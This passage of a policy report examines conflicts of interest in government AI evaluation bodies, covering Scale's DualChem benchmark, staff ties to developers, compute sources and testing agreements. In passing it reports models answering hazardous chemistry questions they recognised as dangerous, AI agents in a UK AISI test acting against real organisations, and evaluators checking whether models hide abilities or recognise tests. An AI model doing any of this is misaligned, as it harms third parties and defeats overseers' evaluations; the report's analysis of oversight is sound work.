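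Scale AI, which sells training data and tests for AI models, has its own agreement with the centre, which the two announced in February 2025. The agreement's first public result, a test called DualChem, came out in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions about chemistry that has both beneficial and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a particular substance. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. The test is meant to measure how much a model helps a novice and whether it withholds information when it should.

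Scale ran about 30 leading models on DualChem. On average they answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. Models often recognised that a question had a dangerous use and answered anyway. Answering is sometimes reasonable, since many such questions come from students and working chemists. But Scale expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and they did not.

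The partnership grew out of Scale's contact with the centre in its early days, according to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. That kept the company from steering the research towards whatever it found easiest to sell. Scale still hopes to sell more of this kind of work, and Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about.

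Scale's ownership is a bigger problem. Meta, which trains its own advanced models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025, four months after Scale and the centre announced their agreement. Scale has also long sold training data to other developers. DualChem is useful only if models have not been trained on its questions, and Fenkell says that Scale has kept them private. The government is therefore trusting Scale to keep the questions from all developers, including Meta.

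There is no evidence that Scale has leaked anything, and the published results are not especially favourable to developers. But CAISSI could rely less on trust by keeping its own copy of the questions and scoring rules, running the test itself, and writing some extra questions that Scale never sees. If Meta's models did much better on Scale's questions than on CAISSI's, there would probably be a problem, such as leaked questions.

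### Hiring and borrowing people from developers

Former employees of AI developers already do much of governments' AI testing. UK AISI says that its more than 100 technical staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In April 2024, the US Commerce Department announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

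A secondment creates a stronger conflict of interest than an ordinary hire. Seconded researchers work temporarily for the evaluation body but keep their jobs at the developer, which may go on paying them. They may have to criticise a model built by colleagues they will soon rejoin. American agencies borrow many outside experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which covers universities and nonprofits but not ordinary companies, so OpenAI could not use it to lend a researcher to CAISI.

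People who have left a developer for good may still own its shares. A tester can sell shares in Alphabet in a few minutes, but shares in a private company are harder to sell because the company often restricts who may buy them and when. The tester might therefore need the developer's permission to sell the shares and end the conflict of interest.

### Ian Hogarth's investments

The British government faced this problem in June 2023, when it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the first chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became UK AISI. He had invested in more than 40 start-ups, many of them working on AI, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?*.

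When the UK government announced Hogarth's appointment, it said he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) or tools to make them safe. It also promised regular checks as the taskforce's work changed. The agreement took effect on 14 June 2023.

In September Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords communications and digital committee, asked for more information. The most senior civil servant at DSIT, the science and technology department, replied that a full review had led to a signed joint statement with Hogarth. The department summarised its approach but withheld the statement, saying it was commercially sensitive.

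The UK government later named the four investments that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. Anthropic and Stability AI trained models, and Conjecture was an AI safety company in London. Lakera sold software to protect AI systems from attack, so a report that AI models were easy to attack could have brought it new customers while hurting Anthropic. An evaluator with shares in a safety company has a reason to exaggerate risks, so the government was right to include safety tools in the agreement.

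The government kept an expert and made him give up the investments that mattered most. Its secrecy is harder to defend, because it could have published the four names in June 2023 without revealing what the shares were worth. Selling the shares could not remove every bias, since early investors often know a company's founders and like their ideas. But that kind of bias is common among experts in any small field, and a government that ruled it out would have few people to choose from.

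### Collin Burns's removal

Ties to Anthropic had a very different result in Washington. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Burns was known for research on how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger AI model.

The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) reports that officials pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked at the company.

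The Commerce Department gave a milder explanation. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still completing new-employee paperwork when the department picked someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. This is consistent with the Post's account, since a call from the White House could have prompted that decision.

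Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. The reported objection to Burns was only about Anthropic, although he had also worked at OpenAI. A worry that he would go easy on a former employer should have applied to both companies. The political dispute explains the difference better than the fact that Anthropic was his more recent employer, though that might explain some of it.

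American law forbids federal employees to work on matters in which they have a financial interest. Burns could have complied by selling any shares he owned or staying out of Anthropic's tests, but neither would have helped if the White House didn't want a former Anthropic employee in the job.

The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, MeriTalk reported. Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official said his appointment was "always intended to be temporary", and the department told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it expected to announce a new director in the coming weeks. In November, ABC News reported that there still wasn't one.

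This would be discouraging to future candidates who come from AI developers. Hogarth knew which shares he had to sell and could keep his job once he agreed to sell them, but Burns apparently lost his job because of something on his CV, which he could not change.

### Leaving for a developer

Evaluators can sell their shares, but they may still hope for a better-paid job at a company they test. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

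A similar move caused a row in Britain in September 2026. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that backs the Alignment Project. He accepted a job managing Anthropic's international affairs and planned to stay on at ARIA. The chair of the House of Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest".

Clifford then resigned from ARIA, but the business and science secretary asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. He agreed to safeguards for those two months. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* points out that ARIA also licenses Anthropic's technology. In UK Parliament's letter *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, the committee asked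 whether the government's rules were strict enough to catch such conflicts before ministers approved an appointment.

Research on other agencies gives mixed evidence about how the prospect of a new job affects officials. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to work for. Ed deHaan and three colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, had generally pursued their cases more aggressively if they went on to join private law firms, apparently to show their skill. The exceptions included some lawyers who left for firms that specialised in defending clients against the commission.

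AI testers who hope to work for a developer probably have both incentives. A developer hiring someone to attack its models before release will want a person who has found serious flaws in other models, so these testers should look hard for flaws. But it might be less keen on someone who insisted on publishing a flaw before the company had fixed it. The hope of a job may therefore do more harm to a body's reports than to its tests.

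### Pay and temporary fellows in the draft Act

Better government pay would make fewer testers want to leave. Section 242 of the U.S. House of Representatives' draft Great American AI Act concerns attracting highly qualified experts in AI and other fields, but it appears among measures on labour-market data, so it may do more for labour-statistics agencies than for CAISSI. The separate House Science bill would cap the number of technical experts at the centre, and a larger budget would help little if the centre could not hire the people it most needed.

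Section 432 of the draft, under the heading of research security, covers "certifications and audits of temporary fellows". Temporary fellows work in government for a limited time, sometimes on the payroll of a company or nonprofit. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, was paying AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

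A certification can reveal only the conflicts of interest it covers. One limited to ties with foreign governments would miss the conflict of a researcher on leave from OpenAI. A fellow who tests AI models would need to disclose who pays their salary, whether they own shares in a developer, and whether they have a job lined up at one. An audit could then compare the answers with pay records and the list of models the fellow had tested.

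### Whether to hire from developers at all

A government could avoid many of these problems by refusing to hire anyone who has worked for a developer. The usual objection is that it would then have too few people who understood the models. When Kelly left the US institute, Fortune (2025) quoted her as saying that no other group in the American government could match its technical skill. She had reason to praise her own staff, but her claim is plausible because the institute had hired people like Christiano and few other agencies had.

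The shortage is worse for some skills than for others. A government can find the chemists that DualChem needed, and the security experts that cyber ranges need, in universities, public laboratories and its own intelligence agencies. People who know how training changes a model's behaviour are much more likely to have worked at a developer. They are also the most likely to notice when a model has recognised a test. Under a complete ban, a body could still write difficult questions but would find it harder to tell whether to believe the answers.

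The need for expertise is a good argument for hiring former employees, but it does little to justify letting them keep their shares, since they would have the same expertise after selling them. It is also a weaker argument for secondments, because the evaluation body can instead offer a developer's researcher a permanent job, or ask for their advice without letting them judge the results.

Keeping new recruits away from their old employer's models for a year or so would remove another part of the conflict, but a small body may not have enough staff to do it. If four people at CAISSI knew how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, and three of them had come from OpenAI in the past year, the fourth would have to test every OpenAI model alone, with nobody qualified to check the work. UK AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, could more easily find a second person.

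## Obtaining compute from national supercomputers, public laboratories and cloud companies

An evaluation body needs its own access to AI chips mainly to run and study open-weight models and to keep its test questions secret. It can get that access from a national supercomputer, a public laboratory or a cloud company, or accept chips as a gift.

Price should rarely decide where an evaluation body gets its compute. Renting the 46,080 GPU-hours in the illustrative budget costs about $138,000, less than one tester's salary. The body should care more about how soon it can start testing, who else might see its tests and who could stop them.

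### Britain's guarantee to UK AISI

Britain's public AI supercomputers make up the AI Research Resource. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has about 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has about 1,024 Intel chips, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Scientists, public bodies and smaller companies can use the machines for free, according to an answer in the House of Lords (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

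Most users have to apply for computing time. One UKRI call for applications, *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, offers 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours for a six-month project. Applying this way would be too slow for an evaluation body. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot AI released the model, when an ordinary applicant would almost certainly still have been waiting for a decision.

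In DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government promised "dedicated compute access" to UK AISI and to the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Each decides how to use its own share. DSIT reasoned that UK AISI has to operate independently and at scale, on reliable machines in "trusted environments". Because UK AISI does not have to apply for compute, it can start a test on the day a model comes out, without first explaining to a panel of academics what it is looking for.

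But DSIT's roadmap does not specify how many chips or GPU-hours UK AISI gets, or which of the two guaranteed users has priority if both want more. GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. Because the guarantee is a policy and not a law, a later government could shrink the share without a vote in Parliament.

If every chip in Isambard-AI ran all year, the machine would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours. One percent of that is enough for ten rounds of open-weight testing on the scale of the illustrative budget. Renting the same amount of compute at $3 an hour would cost about $1.4 million.

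Supercomputers do not suit every test, though. Evaluation is mostly inference, or running a model that has already been trained. DSIT plans to use cloud services particularly for inference and to keep its supercomputers for training and other critical work. Fine-tuning and interpretability research are better suited to the supercomputers.

Cyber tests are riskier on a shared computer. In July 2026, AI agents in a UK AISI test acted against real organisations. UK AISI should therefore not run such agents on a computer that holds university research unless the operators can isolate part of it.

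### Competition for the British machines

In the first three months of the Sovereign AI Fund's compute offer, startups submitted more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in total, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI and Dawn together can supply at most 56.7 million GPU-hours a year, so they would take 14 months to do all that work even with no other users.

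Applicants tend to ask for a lot when something is free, so 67 million probably overstates the need. Still, each company the fund accepts can get up to 1 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. At $3 an hour, that is worth $3 million. If the first seven companies each received the maximum, they would use up to 15% of the machine's hours for a year.

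In June 2026 the fund doubled the compute available to its startups. Two months earlier, according to Narayan, both machines had the same number of chips as when the service opened in July 2025. More capacity may be coming. The government added a call for cloud access to its web page, *AI Research Resource* (2025), in July 2026 and listed the chipmaker AMD as a new partner in August. It also plans to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030. Until new chips arrive, extra hours for startups have to come from other users, and UK AISI cannot show that it has lost compute if nobody has published how much it was due.

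Sharing also creates a conflict of interest for DSIT. Some of the fund's applicants are building frontier AI models, so UK AISI could compete for computing hours with a company it will have to test. The Sovereign AI Unit also has partnerships with Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere, which DSIT describes as a way to gain a UK "stake" in frontier AI.

This conflict is milder than one created by company funding. Ministers control UK AISI's computing hours, so neither Anthropic nor a startup can take them away. Nvidia and Intel have even less leverage, since they can't easily take back chips that Britain has already bought. Using a national machine shifts some of an evaluation body's dependence from companies to its own government.

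### How American laboratories take part in AI tests

The US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories can offer two things that a cloud company can't: staff who know how nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work and are cleared to handle that knowledge, and computers approved for classified information. The department and ten of its laboratories were among the first members of the TRAINS Taskforce, which began in November 2024 and advises CAISI on tests.

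In a secret test, laboratory scientists write questions based on classified knowledge and put them to a model on a classified computer. Testing a closed model this way requires the developer's cooperation. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, and the laboratory later moved Venado to a classified network. The agreement was for scientific research, but it shows that a developer can let others run its model on a computer where the developer cannot see the questions.

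The scientists then judge the answers. They may be able to publish only a general conclusion, because the questions and correct answers are secret. Outsiders therefore have to trust the scoring, so any tie between the laboratory and the developer matters more.

### The testbed programme in the draft Act

A draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would formalise this cooperation. Section 401 would give the energy secretary and the head of NIST a year to set up a joint programme that uses the laboratories' computers, staff and testbeds (facilities built for trials) to test AI systems. The programme would prioritise security, including cyberattacks by AI agents and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and could use classified testbeds where necessary. Developers could submit models voluntarily.

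The programme would also have to measure how much compute the tests need and look for ways to use less. That could help with Obernolte's problem that nobody knew how much money the centre needed.

Section 402 would have the laboratories provide their help under an agreement and "on a reimbursable basis". CAISSI could easily afford the machine time, but experts would cost more. If it borrowed eight scientists for a year at $250,000 each, it would owe $2 million, a fifth of its 2026 budget.

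The commerce secretary could waive either requirement when this was "necessary or appropriate" for the Commerce Department's mission. The Commerce Department, as the customer, could therefore excuse itself from paying and from signing a written agreement. Yet the same section gives the commerce secretary no new right to use the Energy Department's money. Lawyers could dispute whether free machine time breaks that rule, because the Energy Department would still pay for electricity and salaries.

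A waiver would help CAISSI in a year when Congress was late with its budget, but a laboratory working for free might put its paying customers first. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the secretary to publish each waiver with an estimate of what the help was worth. The draft calls for only one NIST report on the total value of the agreements, due within a year of the bill becoming law. Since that is also the deadline for starting the programme, NIST might have nothing to report.

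The confidentiality rules could cause more trouble, because they let a company decide which of the information it contributed was confidential. Only that company and the programme's staff could see the confidential information, and the public could not obtain it under freedom of information law. Officials could publish combined results with the names removed. Developers need some protection for trade secrets, but under these rules a company might be able to block a report on its own model if the report relied on information it had supplied.

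The programme would last seven years, while the draft's section on CAISSI would expire after three. Neither is law. A Senate bill, S. 3952, has sections on testbeds and reimbursement with the same titles, according to its text on govinfo, the American government's publishing site.

### Who pays for the nine new supercomputers

In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced nine supercomputers at three laboratories. Its partners on the machines include the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, and the cloud company Oracle (Zhang, 2025, *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*).

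| Laboratory | Machines | Companies named | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne, Illinois | Equinox (10,000 GPUs) and Solstice (100,000 GPUs) | Nvidia, Oracle | Equinox expected in 2026; no date given for Solstice |
| Argonne, Illinois | Minerva, Janus and Tara | – | – |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Lux | AMD, HPE, Oracle | First projects expected in October 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Discovery | AMD, HPE | Delivery in 2028, use from 2029 |
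| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Mission and Vision | HPE, Nvidia | 2027 |

A government usually buys a supercomputer and decides who uses it. At Oak Ridge, by contrast, the US Department of Energy will host two supercomputers, companies will supply the machines and the capital, and both sides will share the computing power, according to an official quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025). The official expected many more such deals. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes the same model of "shared investments and shared computing power" at Argonne. NVIDIA says the arrangement for Solstice, one of the Argonne supercomputers, includes "industry investments and use cases".

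The Los Alamos machines seem to depend more on public money, since the laboratory made its project contingent on future appropriations. The NNSA, the Energy Department agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, announced more details about the machines in July (NNSA, 2026). Los Alamos will use one of them, Mission, for nuclear weapons work, which would presumably take priority over testing AI models.

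The public does not know how much the companies are paying. The Oak Ridge announcement gave a combined figure of more than $1 billion in public and private investment, and spokespeople for the laboratories gave Zhang no further details. The Argonne announcement also leaves out how the partners will divide the machine time and whether Oracle could rent its share to an AI developer.

Small differences in how Solstice is split would be worth a lot of money. A tenth of it is 10,000 GPUs, or 87.6 million GPU-hours a year, about 1.5 times what Isambard-AI and Dawn can supply together. At $3 an hour, that tenth is worth about $263 million a year. If an auditor doesn't know whether a company's share is 20% or 50%, their estimate of its value could be off by almost $800 million a year.

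These machines have also been slow to arrive. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Lux would come online within six months. StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* later described it as still under construction, with the first projects due to start a year after the announcement. ALCF's *Genesis Mission* page describes Argonne's Solstice and Equinox as "in early stages of development". A year is quick for a supercomputer, but an evaluation body that needs to test a model next month would do better to rent chips.

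### Cost, data and ownership in the Genesis Mission contracts

Many of these machines will serve the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to speed up science with AI, which the Energy Department leads. The department had chosen 278 projects by July 2026. The programme is for research, not for testing dangerous models, but its contracts show what a laboratory and a company owe each other when they work together.

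Companies must cover at least 20% of the cost of research and development, and 50% for demonstrations and commercial uses, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) lets them contribute in cash or in kind. Their share must come from non-federal sources, and the department must be able to verify it when the company applies.

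On a $10 million research project, a developer would owe at least $2 million and could cover part of that by offering use of its own models. If it valued that use at its list price for tokens, the contribution might cost it much less than $2 million. The sample refers to federal accounting rules for such contributions, so an auditor should check how the developer applied them.

These contracts are "other transactions", which fall outside the usual federal procurement rules. They let the department claim significant rights over new inventions and data, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The laboratories' own contracts have matching terms. The *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, has a clause on the programme, and Brookhaven National Laboratory (2026) has one with the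 same title.

Under the Fermilab clause, a project can be open or proprietary. In an open project, the government gets unlimited rights to the data it receives, and the clause encourages researchers to publish. In a proprietary project, the partners can keep some data from the public for up to five years, or longer with permission. This protection covers data from preparing datasets and from creating an AI model. The government can still use the protected data and show it in confidence to people evaluating the work.

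The clause also covers tests, because it defines "AI artifacts" to include models, weights, prompts, outputs and "test/evaluation suites". The partners have to negotiate the rights to these in a separate contract called a bridge agreement. If a laboratory and a developer built a set of hard biology questions together, the developer could gain rights to the questions and train its next model on them. A laboratory that expects to test AI models should therefore write its tests outside these projects.

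For two years after a proprietary project ends, the partners need the department's written approval to give the project's non-public data to anyone under foreign control. That probably includes UK AISI, so a test written under such a contract might not be available for a joint British and American evaluation.

### When a laboratory judges a partner's model

In October 2026 Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies put $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits into the Genesis Mission Consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). That is 240 times CAISSI's 2026 budget, though the contribution may be worth less than $2.4 billion if the companies valued their tools at list price.

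A laboratory might be using Anthropic's tools to design new materials when CAISI asks its scientists whether Anthropic's next model could help someone make a nerve agent. The laboratory would have a conflict of interest, because it wants to keep the tools.

The Genesis Mission contracts might not cover this conflict. The Department of Energy's sample agreement requires companies to have a conflict-of-interest policy, disclose conflicts and agree with the department on how to handle them. Fermilab has the same duty. But the clause defines an organisation's conflict as a failure, or apparent failure, to be impartial "in conducting activities under this agreement". The nerve agent test would fall under a separate agreement, and the laboratory would still be impartial in its materials research, so it would have nothing to disclose under the clause.

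The federal law on financial interests does little to fill the gap, because contractors run most national laboratories and their scientists are not federal employees. The laboratories' main contracts have their own conflict-of-interest rules, which may help. CAISI could settle the matter by asking a laboratory, before each test, for a list of everything it receives from the developer.

The size of the conflict depends on what the laboratory and the company share. Oak Ridge's partnership with AMD is a fairly weak tie to any model. AMD sells chips to developers and has agreed to let OpenAI earn up to about a tenth of its shares by buying those chips, but one bad test result would hardly change that business. Free use of a developer's models is a closer tie, which a laboratory or UK AISI could end by paying for the tokens.

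Joint research between laboratories and AI companies creates the hardest conflicts of interest. In 2025 Anthropic announced a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, which it had developed with NNSA and national laboratories. If CAISI asked the same scientists whether the filter worked, they would be evaluating their own work. Los Alamos soon came to evaluate OpenAI's products, do research with the company and use its technology. In 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a joint study of how well OpenAI's models could help with laboratory biology, and six months later OpenAI agreed to install a model on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer.

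There are good reasons not to be too suspicious of these partnerships. Working closely with a developer teaches scientists how its models behave. A weapons scientist's career depends far more on the Energy Department than on OpenAI, and a laboratory that missed a nuclear danger would suffer for it. None of the partnerships has produced evidence that a result was softened, but outsiders would be unlikely to see such evidence if it existed, because the most sensitive tests are secret.

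CAISI could assign the test to scientists who have never worked with the developer and ask a second laboratory to score the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. With 17 national laboratories to choose from, that should be possible for cybersecurity and much of biology. It would be harder for nuclear weapons, because only Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of American warheads. If both were working with the same developer, CAISI would have no other laboratory to ask.

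### Cloud companies with a stake in the developers

Cloud companies are the quickest source of compute. An evaluation body with an account can often start within hours, pay for what it uses and stop when the test is finished.

Public contracts are a poor guide to how much computing power the bodies buy. Departments often buy cloud services through large shared contracts, which don't list a small body's spending under its own name. A notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, covers a £5 million contract to support UK AISI with research and evaluations, but the contract pays for expert work, not cloud servers.

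It matters who sells the compute because the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all have stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic and also train their own models. Oracle does less model development, but it rents data centres to OpenAI on a huge scale.

People tend to worry that a cloud company will read an evaluation body's test questions. This risk is most serious when the body rents chips to run a secret test on an open-weight model, since a cloud company that trains its own models would benefit from seeing the questions. But cloud contracts normally forbid reading customers' files, and a company caught reading a government's would lose far more business than a benchmark is worth. Even without reading any files, the company could tell from its billing records when a large test had started.

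Price and supply are more likely to cause trouble. A large discount is a gift, even if it appears on an invoice, and an evaluation body that has budgeted around one will find it hard to change sellers. When chips are scarce, the seller must also choose between a developer that spends billions of dollars and a testing body that spends thousands, and could delay the test without wanting to influence it.

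An evaluation body can avoid depending on one compute seller by keeping accounts with two and writing software that runs on both. DSIT has adopted similar principles for the AI Research Resource, which is to use many suppliers and let users move their work between systems. But the government chooses compute suppliers on value for money, security and performance, according to a ministerial answer published by UK Parliament (2026). These criteria do not include whether a supplier owns a stake in a company that UK AISI tests. As the resource adds cloud services, UK AISI's guaranteed share could come partly from a developer's main investor, so DSIT should also check for such stakes when choosing suppliers for that share.

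### Donated compute in the American research resource

The US National Science Foundation, which funds university research, started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 with help from other agencies and companies. The pilot gives researchers compute, data and models. Nvidia promised support worth $30 million, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on subjects including AI safety and evaluation.

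Bills in Congress, including the CREATE AI Act, would make the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) permanent. The draft Great American AI Act has a separate section on NAIRR, and its section 401 would bring the NAIRR pilot into the testbed programme. A test of OpenAI's models under that programme could then run on compute from Microsoft or use credits from OpenAI itself.

A gift to NAIRR is safer than a gift to an evaluation body because the foundation stands between the donor and the researcher. NAIRR also has many donors, so it is less likely to depend on any one of them. An individual researcher may still depend on one company, because Microsoft's credits buy only Microsoft's services.

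Congress could keep the donations and avoid most of the conflict by barring researchers from using a company's gift to test models in which that company has a stake. The foundation would have to rent compute for those tests, which it could afford at current prices.

### Choosing a source for each kind of test

Most evaluation bodies will need more than one source of compute. Rented cloud chips are the best choice for testing a new open-weight model in its first week. A guaranteed share of a national supercomputer is better for long fine-tuning and interpretability projects, provided the government publishes the size of the share. Classified laboratory machines are worth the delay and paperwork when the test questions would help someone build a weapon. Donated compute is safest when it goes to outside researchers who are not evaluating the donor's models.

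| Source | Cost to the body | Speed | Secrecy | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National supercomputer | Free to public bodies in Britain | Immediate with a guaranteed share; slow for ordinary applicants | Good if operators can seal off part of the machine | On ministers, who also want to help startups |
| Public laboratory | Reimbursement under the draft Act, unless waived; experts cost more than machines | Slow for a new machine or agreement | Best for classified questions, but outsiders cannot check the scoring | On a few laboratories, some of them partners of developers |
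| Commercial cloud | About $3 per GPU-hour | Often hours | Relies on the contract and the seller's security | On sellers that often own part of a developer |
| Donated compute | Free | Depends on the donor and the programme | Relies on the donor, which may have a stake in the result | On a donor that can stop giving |

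## Negotiating access to unreleased models

An evaluation body can rent chips and hire testers, but it can't test an unreleased model until the developer grants access. Developers in Britain and the United States do this voluntarily, and the agreed terms determine what testers can find out and what they can tell anyone else.

### The terms of a testing agreement

Access can start while a developer is still training a model, a few weeks before release, or on release day. Early access leaves time to fix a serious flaw. It also lets evaluators test the model while only the developer's staff are using it, when it could already do harm inside the company. But the developer may keep changing the model after the test. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking and released a different version to the public. A testing agreement should name the version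 under test and require the developer to report later changes.

Evaluators need far more time than the test itself takes to run. GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours to break into the Zero Energy cyber range, but evaluators also have to connect a model to their software, throw out broken runs, read what the model did and check whether it recognised that it was being tested. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Developers want short tests because a rival could release first. A minimum testing period for all developers would ease that worry, because accepting it would not put any of them behind their rivals.

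The parties also have to decide how deep the access goes.

| Access | What testers can learn | Why a developer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What a customer could do with the product | Cost, and fear of early leaks |
| A version with reduced safeguards | What an attacker who got past the filters could do | A leak would give criminals a more dangerous tool |
| Internal reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers | Whether the model has recognised the test or is planning to deceive | Rivals could use the text to train their own models |
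| Weights | How easily someone could remove the refusals, and what happens inside the model | A thief would get the whole model |

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only query a model will miss problems they could find with its weights. They are probably right, but copying the weights to a government computer gives thieves a second place to steal them from. An evaluation body can avoid most of that risk by running its own software on the developer's computers. The developer would then see the testers' methods, but that is a smaller loss than a stolen model.

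If tests run on the developer's computers, the agreement should bar the developer from keeping the questions or training on them. If they run on the government's computers, the developer will want proof that the model is safe there. A developer would have good reason to ask UK AISI for that proof, because agents under test there acted against real organisations in July 2026. The agreement should also state who pays for the tokens, because free use is a gift to the evaluation body from the company it is testing.

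Finally, the parties must settle who may publish the results and who may edit them. A developer can fairly ask to check a draft for trade secrets and for flaws it has not yet fixed, but not to control the conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. That condition gives the company a veto, even if the company never uses it. A safer agreement would give the developer a fixed time, such as ten working days, to mark passages it wants removed, and let the evaluation body decide whether to remove them.

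### What the American and British agreements make public

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

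The centre has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five, not including Meta. NIST said that the new agreements support testing in classified settings and that evaluators from other parts of government may take part. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations.

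Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* quotes a senior official of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, praising the centre for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis".

The British government has published its memoranda with three developers, which are mostly about using AI and include a few lines on testing. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to explore AI tools that help citizens find government services and to continue Anthropic's research with UK AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers the use of AI throughout government and possible OpenAI involvement in new data-centre zones. It also mentions a possible programme for sharing technical information with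 UK AISI, but neither document promises access to an unreleased model.

Google went further in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), under which the company is to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. That wording leaves the timing open, so access could begin before or after a model's release.

| Term | American agreements | British memoranda |
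|---|---|---|
| Start of access | Before release, with further tests afterwards | "Priority" access from Google; no dates |
| Length of each test | Not public | Not public |
| Depth | Often reduced or no safeguards; nothing public on reasoning or weights | Not public |
| Whose machines | Classified settings possible | Not public |
| Who pays for tokens | Not public | No financial commitments in Google's; silent in the others |
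| Who sees the questions | Not public | Not public |
| Who may publish, and who reviews drafts | Not public | Not public |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Not legally binding |
| End date | Not public | 36 months for Google; none given for the others |

NIST announced its agreements in press releases without publishing the text. The British memoranda refer to existing partnerships with UK AISI, so the detailed terms of testing are presumably in other documents that the government has kept private. Some secrecy makes sense, since knowing where a government keeps an unreleased model could help someone steal it. But both governments could safely publish the terms on drafts, publication and payment now, because knowing who may edit a report, for example, would not help anyone steal or build a model.

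The memoranda also create a conflict of interest for the British government, because the same department agrees both to use a company's products and to study their dangers. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for jobseekers on GOV.UK, which Anthropic describes as building on the 2025 memorandum. If UK AISI found that people could easily trick Claude into giving dangerous advice, DSIT would have to explain why it had used Claude in a public service.

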